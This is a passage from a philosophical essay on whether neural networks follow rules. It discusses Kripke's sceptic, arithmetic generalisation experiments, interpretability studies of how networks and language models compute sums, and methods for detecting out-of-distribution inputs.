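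For an ordinary classifier, Fenoglio's conclusion seems right. If a teacher accidentally marks the answer 125 wrong, a pupil who has mastered addition can object and may persuade the teacher. A classifier trained on a mislabelled photograph moves slightly towards the wrong label. Its other examples may outweigh that one, but it can't challenge the label. A spam filter's weights usually stay fixed after release, so a user who clicks "not spam" may change nothing until the developers retrain it. This resembles the walker's training without the custom of using signposts. The signalling agents seem to be in the same position, since a faulty reward would have taught them to signal differently.

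Language models are a harder case because they can dispute a correction and give reasons. Fenoglio replies that behaviour alone could never show that a system has a position in a practice. This protects the view from counterexamples but makes the answer depend heavily on how we define a practice. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

### Mistakes by somebody else's standard

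Even if a spam filter takes no part in a practice, its training objective might still provide a standard for mistakes, but only on the training examples. The objective is a formula that penalises wrong answers. Developers calculate the penalty from the training examples, and a network that computes a quus-like function could match all of them, so the objective doesn't determine which outputs are wrong for other inputs.

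The designers' purpose covers more cases. If they wanted a network that adds any two whole numbers, a wrong answer to a 21-digit sum is a mistake, whatever the training set contained. We judge other machines the same way. Wittgenstein observed that when we use a drawing of a machine to show how it will move, we tend to forget that its parts can bend, break or melt. Kripke argued that whether such an event counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, so the machine alone doesn't determine which function it should compute. According to Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), Kripke hinted in a footnote at how the argument threatens the idea that the mind is a computer program, and developed it in unpublished lectures. Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) presents the argument as a consequence of Kripke's case against dispositions.

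The designers' purpose cannot answer Kripke's original challenge, because the sceptic can still ask what makes it true that they meant addition by "add". But most people are confident that designers do mean addition, and on that assumption we can say when a network has made a mistake. The designers set the standard, and the network does not have to understand or accept it.

A classifier's purpose may not cover every case either. Developers who want to remove abusive comments may never have considered "nice work, genius". If nothing in their purpose or in the users' practice covers sarcastic praise, neither verdict is a mistake until someone decides whether such praise counts as abuse. Wittgenstein remarks that it would almost be more correct to say that every step needs a new decision than that it needs an intuition. This describes much content moderation quite well, though it sounds exaggerated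 for addition. People can also have different purposes, so a shop that sends a newsletter, a customer who forgot signing up for it and the developer of a spam filter may disagree about whether it is spam.

### Sums longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to criticise how researchers test language models. Held-out cases and tests on unusual inputs only add to a model's finite history of use, so good results on them cannot prove that the model has acquired the rule that covers all further cases.

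To illustrate this, Barman and colleagues trained language models on 50,000 sums each and tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | Correct with 1–2 more digits | Correct with 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
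| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Some changes to the models helped. When the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B extra information about how to line up the digits, it got 72.9 per cent of sums right with one or two more digits, and 34.2 per cent with three or four. The extra information did not cover carrying, so much of the original failure may have come from losing track of the columns. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test a model's ability to represent numbers as well as its ability to add them.

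### Tests of abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues propose testing two abilities that they consider essential for extending a rule. Abstraction means replacing particular values with variables, and recursion here means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters: four Qwen, three Llama, two SmolLM2 and one OLMo 2.

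In one abstraction problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write her income as a formula, (a − b − c) × d. It then had to use its own formula for a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. There were 214 such pairs of problems. Two Qwen models did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly, but differed when they had to use their own formulas:

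| Model | Solved directly | Solved with its own formula | With its own formula and numbers of up to 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The direct scores hid a real difference between the models. The fall in the last column is weaker evidence about abstraction, because Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3 per cent when it received the same list of large numbers and solved the problems without its formula. It seems to have had trouble calculating with large numbers, whether or not it used a formula.

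In the recursion test, five of the models had to add numbers by a given procedure and record every step. The procedure was to add the last digits of both numbers and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, pass on the new carry, remove the last digits of both numbers and repeat. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 to 39 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero.

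Even the correct sums often did not come from the procedure. On five-digit sums, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers came with correct working. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote 0 as the result for every column, and the last line of its working implied an answer of 100000. It then gave the right answer, 96460. The model must have reached this answer some other way, so the correct answer is not evidence that it followed the procedure.

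These results do not show how current reasoning models handle long sums. The ten models tested did not include the leading systems of late 2026, and Barman and colleagues switched off the "thinking" mode in which the Qwen3 models work through a problem before answering.

### Do people's slips excuse the models?

People make mistakes in long calculations too. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* reports that o1-mini multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2 per cent right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. That model is now well out of date, but the essay's comparison with a child is still useful. A nine-year-old who could multiply four-digit numbers perfectly would pass an exam, and nobody would test her on longer ones. According to the essay, most people would probably make mistakes or lose patience with very long multiplications, though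 it gives no measurements.

Random slips would make accuracy fall gradually as numbers get longer, with no sudden drop just past the lengths seen in training. A clerk who gets one column in 200 wrong, for example, will get about 90 per cent of 20-digit sums right (0.995²⁰) and about 89 per cent of 24-digit sums. Lucie-7B's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 13.6 per cent when the numbers became one or two digits longer than those in training, a drop too sudden for random slips to plausibly explain.

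The decline in the recursion test is less clear. If Qwen3-32B had the same chance of error in every column, its 90 per cent accuracy at five digits would fall to 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, at 35 digits. It scored 39 per cent, not far below that. The same calculation predicts 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, but the model got none right. Errors on long sums are therefore weak evidence that a system lacks the rule, while a collapse just beyond the trained lengths is much stronger evidence that its ability depends on those lengths.

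A clerk who finds a wrong digit in her sum accepts that it was a mistake and corrects it, because she was trying to add. Her correction helps to show which rule she was following, even though her original answer did not fit it.

### Doubts about facts and doubts about evidence

Barman and colleagues draw on two doubts that should be kept separate. Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no fact about which rule someone is following, even if we know everything about her. The second doubt is practical and concerns whether we have enough evidence to expect a system to keep giving the right answers.

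The collapse on longer sums supports only the practical doubt, because it shows that these models add incorrectly at some lengths. Kripke's sceptic would raise his challenge even against a girl who had never made a mistake. The tests of abstraction and recursion can't answer him either, because they are finite and he could invent a quus-like version of each. The tests are still useful because they can reveal failures that a score for correct answers would hide.

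The sceptical argument also gives no reason to treat networks differently from people. Boghossian points out that it would apply to anything said to have meaning or content. Someone who accepts it for networks must either accept it for people too or explain what people have that networks lack. A shared practice of correction may be part of that explanation, but on Kripke's view it still provides no fact that settles which rule is being applied.

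The practical doubt is easier to deal with. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares testing a model to giving children exams and checking computer chips before sale. These tests do not refute the sceptic, but they give people enough assurance to rely on the results. The essay argues that scores alone are poor evidence and that it helps to know how a system reaches its answers. It also warns that a model's written working may not show this. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote wrong steps but gave the right answer. Evidence about the mechanism could support the claim that a network has an implicit rule in Davies's sense, which requires its verdicts to have a common cause but does not require the network to have a standard of its own.

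Evidence about how a system works internally can add a lot to tests of its behaviour, as it does for computer chips. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, so no manufacturer can test them all. Engineers trust the circuit on untested pairs because they know how it handles each digit and passes on the carry.

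## What is found inside networks that generalise

Nobody designed the circuits in a trained network, so researchers have to reconstruct them after training. The four accounts lead to different expectations about what researchers will find.

If a network decides new cases by similarity, it should contain traces of particular training cases, and damaging one trace should mainly affect inputs similar to that case. If it has acquired a rule in Davies's sense, altering one component should change the verdicts on all the cases the rule covers. The judgement account predicts less, though a Kantian would expect any rule researchers find to depend on something else that determines which cases fall under it. On the sceptical account, even a complete wiring diagram would not settle which outputs are mistakes.

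Arithmetic is a good place to test these expectations, because everybody agrees on the right answers and mathematicians know several ways of computing them.

### Three ways of looking inside

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property of the input, such as whether a number is even, from the network's internal activity. In ablation, they switch off a component, or hold it at its average level, and measure what the network then gets wrong. In a causal intervention, they change a component's activity, often by replacing it with its value from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

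A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains enough information to work out a property, but not that the network uses that information.

The information a probe finds in a network may not come from training. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to halve even numbers, and to triple odd numbers and add one, with numbers written in base 8. A probe read a number's remainder on division by 16 with perfect accuracy from a trained network, from a network with random weights and from the digits alone, because the last two digits determine the remainder. The first digit of the answer was harder to read, and a probe got it right 61 per cent of the time from the digits alone, 85 per cent from the random network and 99.5 per cent from the trained one.

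Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested whether the learned features were useful. A new output stage, trained on only 1,000 numbers, reached 96 per cent accuracy using the trained network's first half, compared with 27 per cent using a random first half.

### Adding on a clock

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of calculated examples, such as sums in modular addition, where numbers wrap round as hours do (on a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3). Sometimes a network fitted all its training examples but did no better than chance on held-out ones. Long afterwards, its accuracy on the held-out examples rose to 100 per cent. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

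In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues, and separately Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, worked out how such networks compute modular addition. According to the summary of their work in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the networks place the numbers on a circle, which turns addition into rotation.

On the twelve-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. The number 8 is then a turn of 240 degrees and 7 a turn of 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn and another 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. A network can do this without handling angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them by two formulas from school trigonometry:

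cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. The formulas give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

With one circle, neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart. Suppose each possible answer is scored by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87. Now add a second circle on which each hour is a turn of 150 degrees. The result again lands exactly on 3, but on this circle 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and no other answer scores more than 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that features from several such circles are enough to represent modular addition for every pair of numbers,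 so a network does not need to store the pairs.

The same few components therefore serve all 144 pairs of hours, as the acquired-rule account predicts. This mechanism is more complete than the parity unit in Gray's networks. Nobody stated the rule, and schools don't teach it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same mechanism in an image-generating network that did sums with pictures of numbers, so it isn't limited to one design.

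It is less clear why training arrives at circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find an efficient solution just because one exists, and that earlier work had not fully explained why it does in this case.

### A rule that forms before it shows

Although accuracy jumps suddenly late in training, the network's internal features change gradually. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the circular features grow stronger and the irregular ones weaken while held-out accuracy is still flat.

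*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they failed to generalise, with some scoring 0.40 per cent. Yet the angles in their weights still mostly added up correctly, and idealised networks built from those angles reached 95.8 per cent accuracy. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present.

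The researchers contributed to that success by supplying the clean form of the circuit. But arbitrary angles would not have worked, so much of the rule must have been in the weights. By Davies's standard these networks did not yet have the rule, because something else was producing their answers. Still, a network with a very low score may have learned something general.

The delay is avoidable. In Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiments, every network fitted its training numbers within 1,500 steps, and those trained on enough different numbers generalised at about that point. A network needed about 6,000 different numbers written in base 8 to reach 90 per cent accuracy on held-out cases, but only about 400 in base 6.

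Carrying seems to explain why some bases are easier than others. In base 8, tripling the digit 5 gives 15, which passes on a carry of 1. If a carry of 1 comes in from the right, the total is 16 and the carry passed on is 2. A change in the last digit can therefore spread a long way to the left. In base 6, tripling the digit 5 passes on a carry of 2 whether the total is 15, 16 or 17. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used this to predict which bases would be easy before training any of the networks being compared. A second prediction, for multiplying by 5 instead of 3, also held. Base 10 became easy, needing fewer than 500 numbers, while base 6 needed about 10,000.

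### When symbols have no fixed meaning

The clock circuit works because each number always has the same place on the circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this consistency in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained a small transformer on sequences of facts such as "dc = c", where the letters stand for the elements of an operation like clock addition, and each new sequence reassigns them. From "dc = c", the network can work out that "dp =" should be completed with p, because d left c unchanged, as adding 0 would.

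The network became nearly perfect, even on types of operation that were missing from its training. It had learned several partial rules and did not use circles. The rules were: copying an answer that appeared earlier, copying the answer to the same pair in reverse order, identifying elements that change nothing, and eliminating answers that other facts rule out. On tests that isolated each rule and supplied 50 facts, it scored between 97 and 100 per cent. It scored 60 per cent when it had to chain facts together.

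Using causal interventions, Todd and colleagues found that a single attention head, a component that moves information from one position in a sequence to another, did nearly all of the copying. When an operation's answer depends on order, copying the reversed fact gives a wrong answer, and the head usually promoted that answer just as it promoted right ones. Much the same kind of network can therefore learn one exact circuit or several overlapping shortcuts, depending on what the task makes available.

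### A bag of heuristics

Quirke and Barez (2023) found in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that a one-layer transformer learned ordinary addition by processing the digits in parallel streams, with different algorithms for different positions. They also identified a rare type of sum that the model handled badly.

Unlike those networks, which trained only on sums, large language models mostly pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four such models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68 with numbers up to 1,000. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from a different problem and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. They found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it could solve. About 200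 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's total, were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, for example when the first number is even, or to patterns of digits. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 gets a higher score from all three, so no neuron has to single it out alone. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

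A program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type. On problems that fitted the type, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and on other problems it generally fell less. Switching off neurons of several types, chosen to fit a particular problem, reduced accuracy far more. In another of the four models, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

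These results fit the idea that the model uses many small, overlapping rules, each covering some of the problems. If one component computed every subtraction instead, removing it should have ruined all of them. Removing the neurons for even numbers also should not have damaged so many problems at once if the model had memorised each problem separately.

Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but together those neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly. Pythia-6.9B developed these neurons gradually, without the late switch seen in grokking. The neurons that survived to the end of training already accounted for most of its performance at every earlier stage the researchers examined.

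Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise, so they may have imposed some order of their own. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single unit, and a model that reads it digit by digit might work differently.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from the same family, solves 21 per cent of a set of multiplications when they are written in symbols, 48 per cent as word problems and 73 per cent as Python code. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether such a model uses different neurons for each format or uses the same neurons less successfully in some formats.

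Three Llama models each had a core of neurons that mattered in all three formats. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

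By those layers, a probe can already read the answer from the model's activity, so the repairs may have worked simply because the copied activity carried the right answer across. If so, they show that the formats share a way of expressing the answer, but the difference that caused the failure could lie in earlier layers.

The neurons also change their role between formats more than one would expect from the headline result. When the researchers assigned each shared neuron to types such as "range" or "remainder" in each format, only 30.6 per cent got exactly the same labels in all three formats. For addition the figure was 53.9 per cent. The sets of labels still overlapped substantially, far more than chance would produce, but many of the neurons do not represent a single rule that applies regardless of wording.

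### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a single sum in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. Individual neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model, and used it to work out which features contribute to an answer. They then tested their explanations by changing features in the original model.

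To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. The correct answer, 95, is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

This method never carries a 1. It would still be exact if the rough path were never wrong by more than 4, because only one number within 4 of its estimate has the right last digit. A set of heuristics can therefore form a correct algorithm if each part is accurate enough.

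The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active outside explicit arithmetic. One case was a table of astronomical observations, where an interval of about 39 minutes began at minute 6, so the end time would fall at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal first appeared, gives 1995 as the year of that volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This change shows that the model relies on the feature, whose use extends well beyond texts that resemble one another.

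When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how schoolchildren add, but the tracing found the two paths instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do sums by a separate process. Haiku's written steps contain no mistakes, unlike Qwen3-32B's, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

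This is one example, and the model gave its answer before anyone asked how it got there. A model that writes out its steps first may use them to reach its answer. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

### Right calculation, wrong number of steps

A network's errors can reveal a good deal about its mechanism even if nobody looks inside. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers on a calculation with two loops. The first loop takes an odd number, triples it, adds one and halves the result, repeating until the result is even. The second loop halves that number until it is odd again. Starting from 11, the first loop runs twice, giving 17 and then 26, and the second runs once, giving 13. The network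 sees only the 11 and the 13.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25 per cent in base 3 to 99.7 per cent in the best bases. During training, accuracy rose in jumps and paused at the same levels in different bases, such as 25, 37, 55 and 71 per cent.

The levels match the number of rounds. A quarter of all odd numbers, exactly those whose binary form ends in 001, need one round of each loop. A network at the lowest level gets these right and almost nothing else. At the next level it also handles the eighth of odd numbers whose binary form ends in 1011, such as 11, which need two rounds of the first loop and one of the second. These numbers lie 16 apart, with numbers of other kinds in between, so closeness on the number line cannot explain why a network learns them together.

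Across all bases, in more than 90 per cent of the errors, the networks did the right calculation but with the wrong number of rounds. The network for base 27, for instance, had learned to handle at most three halvings after one round of the first loop. On numbers that need four, it almost always gave twice the right answer. The number 53 goes to 80 in one round of the first loop, then to 40, 20, 10 and 5 in four halvings, so this error would give 10 instead of 5. Like quus, the network's function matches the intended one up to a limit and then differs from it in a regular way.

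Charton and Narayanan studied the networks' outputs, not their components, and left one step unexplained, so their findings are not the full account of what the networks learned that they claim. In an odd base, the last digits of a number do not show how its binary form ends, yet the networks sort numbers by that ending. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks only to convert numbers from one base to another, nearly all failed. When they asked only for the number of rounds, the networks in odd bases got stuck at 25 per cent accuracy by always answering "one and one". Charton and Narayanan write that it "remains a mystery" how the odd-base networks manage the sorting as part of the larger calculation.

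### Writing the partial rules down

If networks contain many partial rules, researchers may be able to list them. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues instead derived rules from the attention heads' weights.

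The simplest rules link an earlier word to the current one. If a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the current word is "speaks", "English" becomes more likely. Other rules suppress an output. For example, "Montreal" earlier in the text makes "English" less likely after "speaks". Somebody who reads only the passages that activate a feature will tend to miss these rules, because the feature doesn't activate where it is suppressed. A third type depends on which of two patterns occurs more often, but the researchers found only a few examples.

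About 100 rules of the simplest type were enough to describe most of the features well. For one feature in the first layer, a single rule about "if" followed by "then" explained most of what it did. Suppressing rules were common even in the first layer, though the paper's estimates range from over a quarter of features to a majority.

The descriptions became less accurate in later layers, where longer rules would be needed. The test was also lenient, because the rules only had to separate a feature's strongest activations from passages where it was completely inactive. A hundred rules is a lot for one feature, and a model has thousands of features. The method also covers only the attention heads, not the layers where Nikankin and colleagues found their arithmetic neurons.

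A version of Kant's regress also recurs here. In the first layer, researchers can replace "Canadian city" with a list of words. In later layers, the rule refers to features that other parts of the network compute. Those features need their own descriptions, and so on until the descriptions refer only to words in the input.

### Many small rules

A neuron that promotes answers from 150 to 180 groups numbers by closeness, as an exemplar model does. One that promotes answers ending in 8 groups 8 with 998 but not with 9, as a rule would. Large models therefore use something like both similarity and rules in arithmetic, often within a single sum.

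Each pattern neuron is a reasonable candidate for a small implicit rule, because it does the same job in many problems. A rule for addition as a whole is harder to locate. In the clock networks, the same rotations produce every answer, so addition is implicit in Davies's sense. In Llama3-8B, researchers have found no component that produces every answer, and addition may be only the usual combined result of the neurons. Once researchers have found the circuit in a clock network, success on thousands of sums is good evidence that the network will get the rest right. A bag of heuristics may still fail on an untested sum because its neurons happen to push too weakly toward the correct answer.

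Large networks don't have to work this way. They learned arithmetic from text, where approximate methods often do well enough, and a different kind of training can favour exact methods. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, and they corrected its intermediate results as well as its final answers. They trained it on problems with up to 32 linked calculations, and it then solved much larger ones perfectly. Also, the models in which researchers have found heuristics are much less advanced than current ones.

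Arithmetic suits this kind of research unusually well because investigators who looked for circles or last-digit tables knew what a correct method would have to compute. Nobody has a formula for identifying abusive comments, so a researcher who finds the features behind a moderation verdict can compare them only with people's labels or their explanations of those labels.

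## Whether a model can tell that a case lies outside what it learned

A classifier for abusive comments will also score a cake recipe or a row of random letters. A human moderator who found a recipe in the queue would realise that something had gone wrong, because applying a rule well includes noticing when it doesn't apply. An ordinary classifier has no step that checks whether an input lies outside what it learned.

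The film-review classifier, for example, calculates its confidence by applying the sigmoid function to the score, whatever produced that score. A letter to a landlord that contains four pronouns and no words of praise or blame scores 2.1, so the classifier gives 89 per cent confidence that it is a favourable review. A longer letter with forty pronouns scores 20.1, which raises the confidence to within about two billionths of certainty. The longer letter is even less like a film review, but each extra pronoun still adds 0.5 to the score.

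### Confidence far from the data

Many neural networks are also overconfident about inputs far from their training data. They use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network of this kind divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's score is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger factors eventually moves it into a region that goes on for ever, where each category's score changes at a constant rate. The category with the fastest-rising score gets further and further ahead, so the network's confidence in it approaches 100 per cent.

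The theorem doesn't directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range. Rejecting low-confidence inputs would not catch the inputs it does cover, because the model gives them high confidence.

Hein and colleagues also proved that the problem does not occur in another kind of network, which builds its scores from terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so with ten categories each gets about 10 per cent. The exemplar formula also uses stored examples but still has the problem, because it divides by the total similarity. A shape at distances 101 and 102 from a dax and a fep gets the same 0.73 as the green circle did at distances 1 and 2.

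Training can also lower a model's confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every category equal probability when the input was noise, which also made them less confident about unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category to the network and proves that, far enough from the data, this category outweighs the others. These methods work best on inputs that are nothing like the training data, and less well on cases such as an unfamiliar fish that looks like a familiar one.

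### Thresholds, distances and sets of answers

The simplest detector flags any input whose most likely category gets a confidence below a threshold. Developers set the threshold by running the classifier on familiar held-out cases and finding the confidence that, say, 95 per cent of them reach. If this is 0.6, the detector would not flag the letter to the landlord.

Other detectors measure how far the input's representation lies from those of the training cases. A common choice is Mahalanobis distance, which Guarini used for his moral cases:

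distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new representation, μ is the average representation for one category, and Σ measures how widely the training representations spread around their category averages. Suppose a representation has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. An input that differs from the average by 3 in only the first number has a squared distance of (3 ÷ 1)² = 9, while the same difference in only the second gives (3 ÷ 3)² = 1. The detector flags an input if even the nearest category is too far away.

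A system that can decline to answer also needs a rule for when to do so. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for passing the case to a person. If the system has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 10 × (1 − p), so it should answer only when p is above 0.9. This works if p is accurate, but the confidence of 89 per cent in the landlord's letter is not a useful estimate of p.

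Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that the confidence is accurate. It produces a set of possible labels in place of a single one. To make the set contain the right label at least 90 per cent of the time, developers can proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label. This number is large when the classifier found the correct label surprising.
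3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new case, include every label whose number is 0.7 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.3.

If a photograph scores 0.55 for "husky", 0.35 for "wolf" and 0.10 for "fox", the answer is "husky or wolf". The guarantee assumes that the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The correct label's score for the new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the cases, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 90.

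Unfamiliar inputs usually break this assumption. If developers switch the classifier from pet photographs to pictures from a forest camera, the old cases no longer show how surprising the right labels will be. Some versions of the method correct for such a shift, but developers must know or estimate how the inputs have changed. If the camera photographs an animal that isn't among the categories, no set of labels can contain the right answer.

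### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

Familiar cases alone don't determine which new cases a detector should treat as familiar. Suppose a detector has learned only from the familiar inputs 1.2, 3.4 and 5.0. These fit the possibility that every number from 0 to 10 is familiar, in which case the detector should accept 4.2, but they also fit the possibility that only numbers very close to those three are familiar, in which case it should reject 4.2.

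Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some situations no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, and gives conditions under which some methods can. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection may be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and the method may collect as many familiar examples as it likes before it stops.

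Garov and Chaudhuri also show what further assumptions make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input is more than 1 away from every familiar one, a detector can safely accept anything within 1 of a familiar example. It would accept 4.2, which is 0.8 from both 3.4 and 5.0, but reject 2.3, which is 1.1 from the nearest examples and may well be familiar. More examples reduce such false alarms. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough.

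The assumption about distance has to come from somewhere other than the familiar examples. That assumption also depends on how the system measures distance, and a network's representation may put two things close together that people consider very different.

### How well detection works in practice

Recent results vary enormously with the kind of novelty. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They set each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar photographs and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. These are the results for one strong classifier, EVA02-L, with the best detector for each collection:

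| Unfamiliar photographs | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection checked for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier collection | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The 655 photographs in the new collection come from ImageNet, where people had given them wrong labels. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that belongs to none of the 1,000 categories, but it was labelled "electric ray". Because the collection is deliberately difficult, the figure doesn't estimate how often detectors fail in ordinary use. Detectors' mistakes on these photographs still matter, because a human check is likely to miss a photograph that has already fooled people.

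Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare a photograph with category names. Developers can give such a model extra names for things outside the categories and calculate

share = similarity to category names ÷ similarity to all names.

Suppose the total similarity of the barb's photograph to the 1,000 category names is 4. Adding the name "Denison barb", with a similarity of 12, reduces those categories' share of the total from 1 to 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, and the detector flags the photograph. The best model wrongly accepted 72 per cent of the new photographs without extra names, 51 per cent when a language model supplied names of things similar to each category, and 6 per cent with the correct outside names. The representation already distinguished most of these objects from the familiar ones, but the system could not use the difference without the right concepts. Someone else had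 to find those concepts for it, a task Kant called reflecting judgement, which means finding a concept for a case that fits none of the available ones.

Even deciding which photographs were unfamiliar took considerable judgement. The researchers started with 2,597 that earlier annotators had not assigned to any category, found that 962 did belong to one, and could not settle on a label for another 980. As a sceptic would expect, they could not have resolved these cases by examining a classifier's weights.

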